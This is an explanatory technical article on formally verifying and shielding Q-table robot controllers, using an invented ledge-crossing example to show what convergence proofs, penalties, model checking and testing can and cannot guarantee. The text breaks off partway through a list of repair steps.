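# Formal verification and shielding of Q-table robot controllers: what can be guaranteed

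## Q-table policies and what a safety guarantee claims

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A robot, or a simulation of one, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and over many tries shifts towards the actions that earn more. In its simplest form, the method produces a Q-table, which has one number for each combination of a situation and an action. The number estimates how much reward the robot will collect in the long run if it takes that action in that situation. A robot with a finished Q-table looks up its current situation and takes the action with the highest number.

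This kind of training aims to maximize reward, but a Q-table that earns a high reward may still send the robot somewhere it should never go. Engineers who want more assurance than a good track record can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. They can also add a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while the robot runs. Both approaches yield theorems about Q-table controllers, but those theorems concern a model of the robot. Applying them to the physical robot requires several further assumptions.

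### The model and the ledge example

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the robot ends up in state s′ if it takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. If a wheel slips more as it wears down, for example, a state that records only the robot's position breaks this assumption, and the modeller has to add the wear to the state.

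The ledge example is a small MDP with numbers invented for illustration. A wheeled robot has to travel along a ledge with a drop on one side. The ledge has two lanes, the near lane N beside the drop and the far lane F, and three columns, which give six cells, N1 to N3 and F1 to F3. The robot starts in N1 and has to reach column 4 in either lane.

The robot has two actions. Forward advances it one column, and with probability 0.1 the robot also slips one lane towards the drop, from F to N or from N over the edge. Away is available only in the near lane and moves the robot from N to F in the same column without any risk. Besides the six cells, the model has a goal state and a "bad" state for having gone over the edge. Once the robot enters either of these, it stays there. Forward then works as follows.

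| Forward from | With probability 0.9 | With probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | N2 | bad |
| N2 | N3 | bad |
| N3 | goal | bad |
| F1 | F2 | N2 |
| F2 | F3 | N3 |
| F3 | goal | goal |

The last row has the same outcome twice because a slip from F3 still lands the robot in column 4.

### From table to policy to Markov chain

Q-learning is the standard algorithm for filling in a Q-table. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, break it into identical steps: the robot observes its state s, takes an action a, observes the next state s′, receives a reward r, and adjusts a single entry of the table:

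Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The term in square brackets is a new estimate of the value of action a. It adds the reward the robot just received to the highest entry in the row for the state it just reached. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

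Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the entry for Forward in N2 is 4. The robot takes Forward, arrives in N3 without slipping, and gets no reward. In N3 the entries are 6 for Forward and 5 for Away. The new entry for Forward in N2 is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 6) = 4.7. The entry went up even though the move had a one in ten chance of ending over the edge, because the update uses only what happened on this try.

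The transition function P does not appear in the update. Watkins and Dayan present this as an attraction of the method, since the learner needs no model of its environment. It is inconvenient for anyone who wants to prove something about the result, because training produces a table but no model, and the model has to come from somewhere else.

The greedy policy, π(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a), always takes the action with the highest entry for the current state. The controller needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, or there is no single policy to check. The ledge table has nine entries, two for each near cell and one for each far cell. Only the near cells offer a choice, so any table that training produces gives one of 2³ = 8 greedy policies. The exact values affect safety only by determining which of these policies the robot follows.

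Once a policy specifies how to choose an action in every state, no decisions remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives the construction. If the policy always takes the same action π(s) in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ is P(s, π(s), s′). If the policy picks actions at random, the probability is the average of P(s, a, s′) over the actions a, weighted by how often the policy picks each one in s.

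If a table's highest entries are Away in N1 and Forward in N2 and N3, the robot in the resulting chain moves from N1 to F1 with certainty, then to F2 with probability 0.9 or to N2 with probability 0.1. The rows above give the remaining transitions. The run N1, F1, N2, bad has probability 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

### What a safety property says

Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) define it more precisely as a property for which every violating run of the system has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Their examples include a water tank's level never falling below one liter and a valve staying open for at least three seconds once opened. A violation of either can be traced to the moment it occurred.

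"The robot eventually reaches the goal" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because at no finite moment can an observer conclude that the robot will never arrive. The difference matters in practice because a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies many safety properties without reaching the goal. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that adding a deadline changes the classification. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because an observer can tell after 30 minutes whether the robot has violated it.

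Two notations cover most of what people prove about Q-tables. The first is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs. Its operator G means "always" and the sign ¬ means "not", so the requirement that the robot never goes over the edge is

G ¬bad

A policy satisfies this formula in the model if every run that the model allows satisfies it. This is absolute safety.

The second notation is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts a bound on the probability of a set of runs. With the diamond ◇ for "eventually", the requirement that the probability of ever reaching the bad state is at most λ is

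P≤λ(◇ bad)

Probabilistic safety can also include a time limit. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) gives the example of checking whether an agent has less than a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe area within 10 steps.

The run N1, F1, N2, bad is enough on its own to violate G ¬bad, even though it occurs only once in a hundred crossings. P≤0.05(◇ bad) holds if the probabilities of all runs that reach the bad state add up to at most 0.05. The two requirements coincide when the probability bound λ is 0, because in a finite chain any run that reaches the bad state does so in finitely many steps, each with positive probability, and so makes the sum greater than 0.

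Whoever writes the requirement has to choose λ and decide what the bound applies to. In the ledge example it applies to one crossing, so a bound that sounds strict can be far too loose over a working week. If the probability of falling is exactly 0.01 per crossing, a robot that makes 100 independent crossings has a 63% chance of falling at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Testing, verification and enforcement

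There are three quite different things an engineer can do with a property once it is on paper.

Testing can expose faults in a controller, and enough trials can support a statistical estimate of the failure rate, but testing cannot show that no fault exists. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a test plan for a learned vehicle controller that includes 500 random trials and another 250 that start the vehicle between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from an obstacle. The close starts are a sensible addition because random starts may rarely produce dangerous situations. Even so, a vehicle that collides on average once in every 1,000 runs has about a 61% chance of completing 500 independent runs without a collision (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

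Verification means treating the finished table as fixed and computing whether the property holds for every behaviour the model allows, including those that no test produced. In the same plan, the team does this by building a Markov chain from a simplified version of the vehicle's state space, writing the safety requirements in PCTL, and running PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The team also asserts that a simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, can perfectly capture the vehicle and its surroundings. That may be fair if the vehicle exists only in the simulator, but for a physical vehicle it would be the most doubtful claim in the plan, and model checking would not support it.

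The property being verified determines how much of a model is needed. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) uses the toy example of an automatic gearbox controlled by a Q-learner. One requirement is that the controller never shifts down in first gear. An engineer can check this without a model of the car by looking at every row of the finished table in which the gear is 1. Another requirement is that the controller never pushes the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute. Checking this also requires a model of how the car responds to gear changes. Similarly, in the ledge example, "never take Forward in N3" can be checked from one row of the table, but checking "never go over the edge" requires both the table and the model.

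Verification also requires that the table has stopped changing. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that if the controller keeps learning after deployment, each update can invalidate earlier proofs, so the checking has to happen while the system runs.

At run time, a shield compares each action with what its own model permits and replaces or blocks the unsafe ones. A monitor raises an alarm when a condition is broken, which helps only if something else, such as a simple fallback controller, can take over. With an adequate shield, the table no longer has to be safe by itself and can even keep changing, because the guarantee rests on the shield. However, Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model it came from, and that the shield cannot protect against something relevant to safety if the model leaves it out.

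### The argument from proof to safe robot

Put together, the case for calling a Q-table robot safe on the strength of a proof runs like this:

1. The model covers what the robot can do.
2. The property expresses the harm that people want to prevent.
3. The table, alone or with a shield, satisfies the property in the model.
4. What runs on the robot is what somebody checked, and it sees the robot's true state.

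Therefore, the robot is safe in the sense that the property states.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. A mathematical proof can establish premise 3. The other three are claims about the world, so the evidence for them has to come from measuring and inspecting the actual robot. If one of them is false, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that robot.

The requirements of premise 1 depend on the kind of property. For G ¬bad, the model has to include every transition that the robot can make, but the probabilities are irrelevant. If the real chance of a slip on the ledge is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the robot can still reach exactly the same cells, so a proof of G ¬bad still holds. A proof of P≤λ(◇ bad) may not, because doubling the chance of a slip makes falls more likely under any policy that risks them. But if the robot sometimes goes over the edge while performing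 Away, the model is missing a transition, and neither proof can be relied on. Könighofer and colleagues give a shortage of data for estimating probabilities as one reason to prefer models that ignore them and assume the worst about the environment. However, a worst-case analysis treats remote possibilities the same as likely ones, so it may find no safe action even where the real risk is tiny.

Premise 2 can fail on the ledge even if every calculation is correct. "Bad" here means only going over the edge, so if somebody is standing in the far lane, the action Away may move the robot into them, and no analysis of the edge will reveal that risk.

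Van Wesel and Goodloe usefully state the assumptions for their gearbox, which many papers don't do. They assume that the car never drives on slopes steeper than 20%, the engine and gearbox work as expected, sensor readings are accurate to within 5%, and the sensors do not fail. A driver can violate the first assumption by taking the car on a steeper hill. The assumptions about slope and machinery belong to premise 1, and the ones about sensors to premise 4.

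Gross and Spieker show why the first half of premise 4 matters. They trained a controller for Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The controller picks its actions at random, with probabilities that it learned. Gross and Spieker found that the probability of a collision was 1 for this controller, but 0 for a version that always takes the most probable action. A Q-table robot can have the same problem. During Q-learning, the robot usually explores by taking a random action a small fraction of the time. If that setting is still on after deployment, a proof about the greedy policy doesn't apply to the deployed controller.

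The second half of premise 4 concerns perception. If a robot is in N2 but its sensors report F2, it will look up the wrong row of a correct table.

### Why a table is easier to check, and where that helps

Most current work on verifying learned controllers deals with neural networks, which replace the table with a long formula that computes a score for each action from the robot's sensor readings. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) starts with the easiest question about such a controller, which is whether it picks an unsafe action for any input in a given region. This question ignores everything that happens after the action, but answering it exactly is still NP-hard, so the computing time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Verifiers often use approximations that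 need less computation but are sometimes inconclusive.

Listing all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions is harder still. In one set of results from Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on the aircraft collision-avoidance task VCAS, while a probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds but found only about 90% of the unsafe region.

For a Q-table, both questions are almost trivial. A program finds the highest entry in each row and notes the rows where that entry's action is on a forbidden list. A table with a million states and five actions has five million entries, which an ordinary computer can read in seconds at most. There are also no states between the rows where the controller might do something unexpected.

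Q-table policies are easier to verify because their list of states is finite, not because they are stored as tables. Gross and Spieker verify neural network policies without analysing the inside of the networks. They start from the initial state, compute the network's action there, add the states that could follow, and repeat until they have the whole Markov chain that the policy can reach. In effect, they turn the network's choices in those states into a table. Their method works for a network of any size, provided that the states and actions are discrete, but the amount of computation grows with the number of states and transitions. For a small grid world with two moving obstacles, the chain had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and the analysis took about 22 minutes, almost all of it spent building the chain.

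The number of states also limits what Q-tables can control. Six sensor readings with ten levels each give a million states, and ten such readings give ten billion. Filling in a table that large is harder than checking its rows, because the robot would first have to try every action in every state many times.

Within those limits, a table makes premise 3 much easier to establish. It doesn't help with premise 2, because a table can satisfy a badly chosen property just as a network can, and it doesn't make the sensors in premise 4 more accurate. On premise 1, Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods assume the environment's dynamics are known or well approximated, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. Replacing the network with a table doesn't solve that problem and can add to it. A real robot's position varies continuously, so someone has to divide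 the floor into cells before building the table, and the model then has to account for what the robot might do from every point in each cell.

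## Why convergence of Q-learning does not make a policy safe

Premise 3, that the table satisfies the property in the model, seems to have a shortcut. Q-learning comes with a convergence theorem, so it is tempting to skip the checking and argue like this:

1. Q-learning converges to the optimal table.
2. The designer penalizes falls, so the optimal table avoids them.
3. Therefore, the table that the robot has learned is safe.

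The theorem behind step 1 is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

### What the convergence theorem says

Watkins and Dayan proved that in a finite MDP with bounded rewards, every entry Q(s, a) converges with probability 1 to Q*(s, a), the expected long-run reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The robot has to try every action in every state infinitely often. Also, for each state and action, the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … on successive tries have to satisfy

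Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

The first condition lets an entry move as far as needed from a bad starting value. The second makes the rates shrink fast enough for the noise from individual tries to average out. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both. A constant rate of 0.5 violates the second. The entry then moves halfway to every new estimate, so it never settles if the outcomes are random.

The main theorem requires a discount factor γ below 1. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end. This extension covers the ledge, because every crossing ends within six actions.

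Watkins and Dayan prove convergence by treating each try as a card that records the state, action, reward and next state. The deck defines an artificial world that replays the robot's past. To find an action's result there, one searches down from the newest card for a matching state and action. One replays that card with probability equal to its learning rate, and otherwise continues to an older match. They show that the current table holds the exact optimal action values for this replayed world. As the deck grows, the replayed world approaches the real one, so the table approaches Q*.

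The convergence theorem requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. A robot that tries Forward in the near lane infinitely often will, with probability 1, go over the edge infinitely often. The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety during training, which has to happen in a simulator or with something to catch the robot.

Later proofs are shorter or more rigorous. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) relies on only one outside result. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives the first proof that a computer has checked line by line, using the proof assistant Lean 4. Such checking is useful because some published convergence proofs in the field were wrong, as Zhang documents.

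Zhang's theorem requires that the robot choose its training actions by a fixed policy, that every state-action pair be reachable from every other, and that the chain be aperiodic. The learning rate at step t must be 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Most Q-learning robots don't explore by a fixed policy, since they usually take whichever action currently looks best, and Zhang lists changing policies among the harder extensions. The ledge example doesn't meet these conditions either unless somebody puts the robot back in N1 after each crossing. The formal proof also doesn't yet give a rate of convergence.

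### The optimum can include falls

Suppose training has succeeded perfectly, and that on the ledge every action costs 1 and a fall costs an extra c, with no discounting. Costs are negative rewards, so the greedy policy takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

The optimal table can be found by working backwards from column 3. The robot needs one more action from F3, at a cost of 1. In N3, Forward has a cost of 1 + 0.1c and Away has a cost of 1 + 1 = 2, so Forward has the lower cost whenever c is below 10.

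With c = 8, the expected cost of Forward in N3 is 1.8, and the expected cost from F2 is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 2.08. In N2, the expected cost is 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.42 for Forward and 1 + 2.08 = 3.08 for Away, so the robot moves away from the edge. The same calculation gives Away in N1. Under the optimal policy, the robot therefore first moves to F1, then reaches F2 either directly or through N2. It slips from F2 into N3 with probability 0.1, goes forward there, and falls with probability 0.1, so its fall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

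| Penalty c | N1: Forward / Away | N2: Forward / Away | N3: Forward / Away | Fall probability of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.065 / 4.13 | 2.85 / 3.05 | 1.5 / 2 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |
| 8 | 4.572 / 4.18 | 3.42 / 3.08 | 1.8 / 2 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 5.79 / 4.2 | 4.8 / 3.1 | 3 / 2 | 0 |

The robot with c = 5 falls in more than a quarter of its crossings, even though nothing went wrong in its training. The policy trades the risk of falling against extra actions. In N3, one extra action removes a 0.1 chance of falling, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a fall exceeds the penalty for ten actions. The fall probability also changes unevenly with c. Raising c from 5 to 5.5 switches N1 to Away and cuts the fall probability from 0.271 to 0.028, whereas raising it from 11 to 1,000 changes nothing.

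Discounting makes distant harm cheaper still. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 20 that lies 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.1 now.

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for failure. Two papers support it, but both assume that each action fully determines the next state, so their results don't cover a robot that can slip. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that any penalty above some finite size makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever avoidance is possible, though the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty. A robot that stays safe forever collects at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward per step, so the penalty must be large enough that even the best unsafe run collects less than that.

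Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They consider undiscounted tasks that end in a goal or an unsafe state, and they set the reward for entering an unsafe state below

(R_min − R_max) · D / C

Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards per step, and D is the longest expected run under any policy. C is the smallest difference in the probability of harm between any two policies, where the difference for each pair is the largest over all starting states. Task rewards can differ by about D · (R_max − R_min) over a run, and the penalty has to outweigh that difference even when changing the policy changes the probability of harm by only C.

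On the ledge, with task rewards between −1 and 0, D is 4.2 and C is 0.099, so the formula gives a penalty of about 42, although any penalty above 10 is enough. The preprint also claims that every penalty smaller than the formula's value leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but on the ledge the optimal policy is safe with c = 20.

Two limits of the approach matter more than the loose bound. First, "safe" here means that the policy minimizes the probability of harm, and that minimum may be high. If the ledge robot had no Away action, it would fall with probability 0.271 under its only policy, and that policy would count as safe. Second, computing D and C requires the transition probabilities. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore give a learning algorithm that estimates the penalty from the robot's value estimates, but it leaves out C, and this omission is justified only when outcomes are certain.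 A designer could instead pick a very large penalty, but in their experiments on a small grid with lava, larger penalties made Q-learning take longer to converge.

Designers can avoid the trade-off by rewarding safety alone. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) translate an LTL formula into a small automaton that generates the rewards. They prove that in a finite MDP, maximizing these rewards amounts in the limit to maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula. For G ¬bad on the ledge, the resulting policy is Away in every near cell, and the designer doesn't have to choose c. This fixes step 2 of the argument but not step 3, because the guarantee still concerns the limit of training.

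### Finite training leaves errors

With c = 20, as before, the optimal policy never falls. The correct cost is 3 for Forward in N3 and 2 for Away. After ten tries of Forward there, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the robot has not slipped once. If the entry is the average cost of the tries so far, it is then 1, and the greedy policy goes forward in N3. In terms of Watkins and Dayan's cards, the table is optimal for a world in which N3 has no drop beside it. Raising the penalty to a million would not change the entry, because the robot has never received the penalty.

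Ten tries may also take a long time to collect. A robot that mostly follows the safe policy enters N3 in about one crossing out of ten. If it tries Forward on 5% of those visits, it gets about one try every 200 crossings, so ten tries take about 2,000 crossings. A careful robot spends little time in the dangerous cells, so the Q-values for those cells are the least reliable in the table.

There are general bounds on how much data is enough. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, study a learner with a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state and action in each round, with rewards between 0 and 1. To bring every entry within ε of Q* with high probability, Q-learning needs a number of samples of the order of

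|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 1,000 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 5 × 10¹³, before constants and logarithmic factors. It is a worst case, and many robots will need far less. But Li and colleagues also construct an MDP with four states and two actions on which Q-learning cannot beat the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). One cause is over-estimation. The update takes the maximum over noisy entries, so it tends to pick the ones that luck has made too high. On the ledge, those include entries for risky actions that happen to have gone well.

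The learning rate also matters. With a rate of 1/t, the textbook choice for satisfying the convergence theorem, the bound that Li and colleagues list includes a factor of 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10³⁰ when γ = 0.99.

Suppose, then, that every entry is within ε of Q*. How bad can the greedy policy be? Let a* be the best action in some state and a the one that the table prefers. The table puts a at least level with a*, and each entry is off by at most ε, so Q*(s, a) is at most 2ε below Q*(s, a*). The robot can lose that much at every step, and discounting the losses gives

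V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε + γ · 2ε + γ² · 2ε + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

where V* is the expected reward of the optimal policy and V^π that of the greedy one. With γ = 0.99, errors of 0.01 can cost up to 2 units of reward.

This bounds the loss in reward, but a policy can lose little reward and still be unsafe. When c = 20, the optimal crossing has an average cost of 4.2. A policy that differs only by going forward in N3 has an average cost of 4.3, which is within 3% of the optimum, but it violates G ¬bad.

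For safety, it is more useful to know when the greedy policy makes exactly the optimal choices. The action gap in a state is the difference between the true values of its two best actions. If every error is smaller than half the gap, the greedy policy picks the best action in that state. At c = 8 the true costs in N3 are 1.8 and 2.0, so the optimal choice is guaranteed only if the errors stay below 0.1. Errors of 0.11 could change the entries to 1.91 and 1.89, and the robot would take Away. That mistake would make the robot safer, because the optimal action in N3 is the risky one.

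At c = 20 the smallest gap on the ledge is 1, again in N3, so errors below 0.5 guarantee that the learned policy is the one that never falls. Each try of Forward in N3 has a cost of either 1 or 21, with a standard deviation of 6. The average needs roughly 550 tries to lie within 0.5 of the true cost with 95% confidence. At one try every 200 crossings, that is about 110,000 crossings.

The gap condition is hard to use in practice because the gaps depend on Q*, and computing Q* requires the model. An engineer who has a trustworthy model can check the finished table against it directly, without knowing how close the table is to the optimum.

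### Monitoring how well a table has been learned

Van Wesel and Goodloe assume that their gearbox controller converges, since its learning algorithm has a convergence proof, but they acknowledge that there is no straightforward way to measure convergence. Tracking recent rewards gives only an estimate, and a drop in rewards may mean only that the environment has changed.

*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes monitors that assess learning better than a reward curve does. The first records every transition to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards. From these it computes the current policy's value in each state, and the bias and standard deviation that limited data causes. In the paper's example, learning counts as good enough once the bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation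 below 2% in every state.

A second monitor computes a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the values of the current policy and an estimate of the optimal one. A third predicts how long the learner will need to evaluate a new policy. The test case was an invented police patrol schedule with 18 states and three actions. The third monitor's prediction of 62 transitions was conservative, since the error fell below the threshold after about 30.

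The first monitor produces no result until the learner has tried every action in every state at least once, and it needs access to the policy and storage for all past transitions. Its thresholds also concern average reward. On the ledge at c = 20, the policy that goes forward in N3 would be rated about 98% optimal (4.2/4.3), above the 50% and 70% that Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho use as example thresholds for the two ends of their interval. These monitors can show that a table is undertrained, which is a good reason not to deploy it, but a passing result is not evidence that the robot will stay on the ledge.

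### Exploration after training

Finally, suppose that c is 20 and the table is exactly optimal, so the robot never falls under the greedy policy, but exploration is still on. If the robot picks one of its two actions at random 10% of the time, it takes Forward with probability 0.05 at each visit to a near cell, and Away otherwise.

Write n₁, n₂, n₃ and f₁, f₂, f₃ for the probability of eventually falling from each cell. From F3 the robot always reaches the goal, so f₃ = 0. The rest follow column by column:

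- n₃ = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005
- f₂ = 0.1 × n₃ = 0.0005
- n₂ = 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × n₃) + 0.95 × f₂ = 0.0057
- f₁ = 0.9 × f₂ + 0.1 × n₂ = 0.00102
- n₁ = 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × n₂) + 0.95 × f₁ ≈ 0.0062

The robot falls about once in 160 crossings. Most of the risk comes from the first move, where a random Forward followed by a slip has probability 0.005.

A larger penalty does not reduce this risk, because the greedy choice is already Away in every near cell. The risk also does not appear in the table, because Q-learning updates each entry as if the robot will act greedily from the next state on. The entry for Away in N1 therefore converges to a cost of 4.2, even though the exploring robot incurs about 4.3 per crossing.

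Switching exploration off removes the risk on the ledge, but van Wesel and Goodloe note that limiting exploration can severely limit what the robot learns. A robot that has stopped trying Forward in N3 will never correct a wrong entry for that action, and it no longer meets the convergence theorem's condition that it try every action infinitely often.

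## Model checking a finished Q-table

Anyone who has the finished Q-table and a model of the robot can calculate the table's risk directly, regardless of how its values were produced.

### Building and solving the chain

In the ledge table that is safe except for one choice, the highest entries are Away in N1, Away in N2 and Forward in N3. This is the optimal table for a penalty of 8, and training with a penalty of 20 can also produce it if the robot happens not to slip in N3.

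The program starts in N1 and keeps adding the states that the policy's actions can lead to, as Gross and Spieker do for neural networks. For this table, it finds all six cells, the goal and the bad state. If the policy were to take Forward in every near cell, the program would find only N1, N2, N3, the goal and the bad state, because the robot would never move away from the edge into the far lane. The program can ignore the rows for cells the robot cannot reach.

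Next, the program sets up an equation for each state. Let x(s) be the probability that a robot in state s eventually reaches the bad state. This is 1 in the bad state itself and 0 in any state that has no route to it. In every other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The risk in a state is therefore the average of the risks in the states that can follow, weighted by how likely each one is. On the ledge, F3 and the goal have no route to the bad state, so their risk is 0. With n and f again standing for the risks in the near and far cells, the rest are

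- n₃ = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- f₂ = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × n₃ = 0.01
- n₂ = f₂ = 0.01
- f₁ = 0.9 × f₂ + 0.1 × n₂ = 0.01
- n₁ = f₁ = 0.01

A robot that starts in N1 falls with probability 0.01. The table satisfies P≤0.05(◇ bad) but violates P≤0.005(◇ bad) and G ¬bad. The solution also gives the risk for every other starting point, such as 0.1 for N3.

The rule that sets the risk to 0 for states with no route to the bad state is necessary because the equations alone may not determine the risk there. For a robot that stays at its charging station forever, the equation reduces to x = x, which any number satisfies, although the true risk is 0.

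The ledge equations are easy to solve in order because the robot never returns to a cell it has left. Most robots do return to earlier states, so a program often starts with every unknown risk at 0 and applies the equations repeatedly until the values barely change. If the program stops too early, its answer can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot waits in a doorway, and at each step it leaves for the goal with probability 10⁻⁷, falls down some stairs with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays. Its true risk of falling is 0.5, because the two exits are equally likely. The first round gives a risk of 10⁻⁷, so a program that stops when the values change by less than 10⁻⁶ would stop there and report 10⁻⁷ as the risk.

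One remedy is to run a second calculation that starts from 1 and works downwards, and to stop only when the two results are close. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) note in their overview of the field, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, that tools offer several solution methods that trade accuracy against computing time. They add that safety-critical systems can require high accuracy, and that the analysis can take a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low.

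### Policies that choose at random

Some Q-table robots don't always take the action with the highest entry. A softmax policy picks each action with a probability that grows with its entry:

π(s, a) = e^(κQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(κQ(s, b))

κ controls how strongly the robot prefers the better actions. When κ is 0, the robot chooses completely at random, and when κ is very large, it behaves almost like the greedy policy.

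A greedy robot using the optimal ledge table for a penalty of 20 never falls. In N3, the table's entries are −3 for Forward and −2 for Away, so a softmax robot with κ = 1 takes Forward there with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. It takes Forward with probability about 0.15 in N2 and 0.17 in N1. Solving the equations with these probabilities gives a fall probability of 0.024. With κ = 5, the fall probability drops to about 0.0001.

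Softmax gives every available action a nonzero probability. A softmax robot that can reach a state with a dangerous action available therefore violates G ¬bad whatever its Q-table contains, and the most anyone can prove is a bound on the probability of a violation.

Random choices also make the chain larger. Gross and Spieker used the model checker Storm to check the same trained network twice on the climbing game Crazy Climber. When the chain included only the most probable action in each state, it had 8,192 states and took 146 seconds to build and check. Including every action the policy might take increased this to 40,960 states and 1,313 seconds.

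Gross and Spieker also ran Storm on the environment without any policy, which gives the highest probability that any policy could produce. On the ledge, this is 0.271, for the robot that always goes forward. If a requirement allows a higher probability than that, every Q-table satisfies it and there is no need to check each one. Usually the bound is too loose to help. In Avoidance, the grid world with two moving obstacles, they found a worst-case collision probability of 1, while the trained policy had a 0.84 probability of colliding within 100 steps.

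That policy had earned an average reward of 6,194 towards the end of training. At 100 points per step without a collision, this means about 62 safe steps per run. A designer who saw only the reward would have had to work out how likely a collision was within any given time.

### What test runs would show

An engineer could also put the robot on the ledge and count falls. If the true risk is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that 100 crossings produce no fall (0.99¹⁰⁰). To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.01, the engineer needs 299 crossings without a fall, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. For a risk of at most 0.001, the number is 2,995. As a rule of thumb, a bound of λ requires about 3/λ crossings without a fall.

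Such a test also rejects many good tables. A robot with a 0.001 risk of falling per crossing, a tenth of the allowed risk, still has about a 26% chance of falling at least once in 299 crossings.

Repeating the test until a table passes undermines the confidence level. Suppose a team retrains the robot after every failed test and then runs 299 new crossings. If each new table has a true risk of 0.01, it passes with probability about 0.05, so after 14 attempts there is roughly an even chance that at least one has passed. Model checking doesn't have this problem, because the team can check any number of tables against the same model without making any of the results less reliable.

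Tests on the physical robot, however, have the major advantage of not relying on the model. If the robot sometimes goes over the edge while performing Away but the model omits this possibility, a few hundred crossings may reveal it, while model checking cannot. Simulator tests lose this advantage if the simulator has the same error as the model.

Statistical model checking simulates random runs of the model and estimates the probability that a property holds, with a stated confidence. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that it works particularly well for Markov chains and properties with a time limit. A Q-table robot with a deadline fits that description. Statistical model checking saves memory because it does not store the whole chain, but it needs as many clean runs as a physical test to support the same bound.

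### Counterexamples

When a table fails a check, a counterexample from the model checker can help explain why. A single bad run refutes G ¬bad, but it may not be enough to refute a probability bound. In that case, the counterexample is a set of bad runs whose probabilities add up to more than the bound.

The ledge table with Forward in N3 has two runs that end in a fall:

| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
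| N1, F1, F2, N3, bad | 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| N1, F1, N2, F2, N3, bad | 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

If the requirement is a risk of at most 0.005, the run through F1 and F2 is enough to refute it. If the requirement is a risk of at most 0.0095, refuting it takes both runs. Both take Forward at N3, which suggests changing the table there.

Changing that one choice to Away brings the fall probability to 0 but raises the average number of actions per crossing from 4.1 to 4.2.

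### Repairing the table automatically

People cannot inspect every run by hand on a table with thousands of rows. Pathak, Metta, Pulina and Tacchella automated the inspection for a simulated robot arm that defends a goal in air hockey, and describe it in their slides, *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*. The arm learned a Q-table over a finite set of states. Every 20 milliseconds, it chose a change of angle from a finite set, using a softmax policy over the Q-values. When the arm entered an unsafe state, the simulator raised a flag and the run ended, so the arm's risk was the probability of ever reaching such a state.

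The procedure has these steps:

1. Train the arm and build the Markov chain of its softmax policy.
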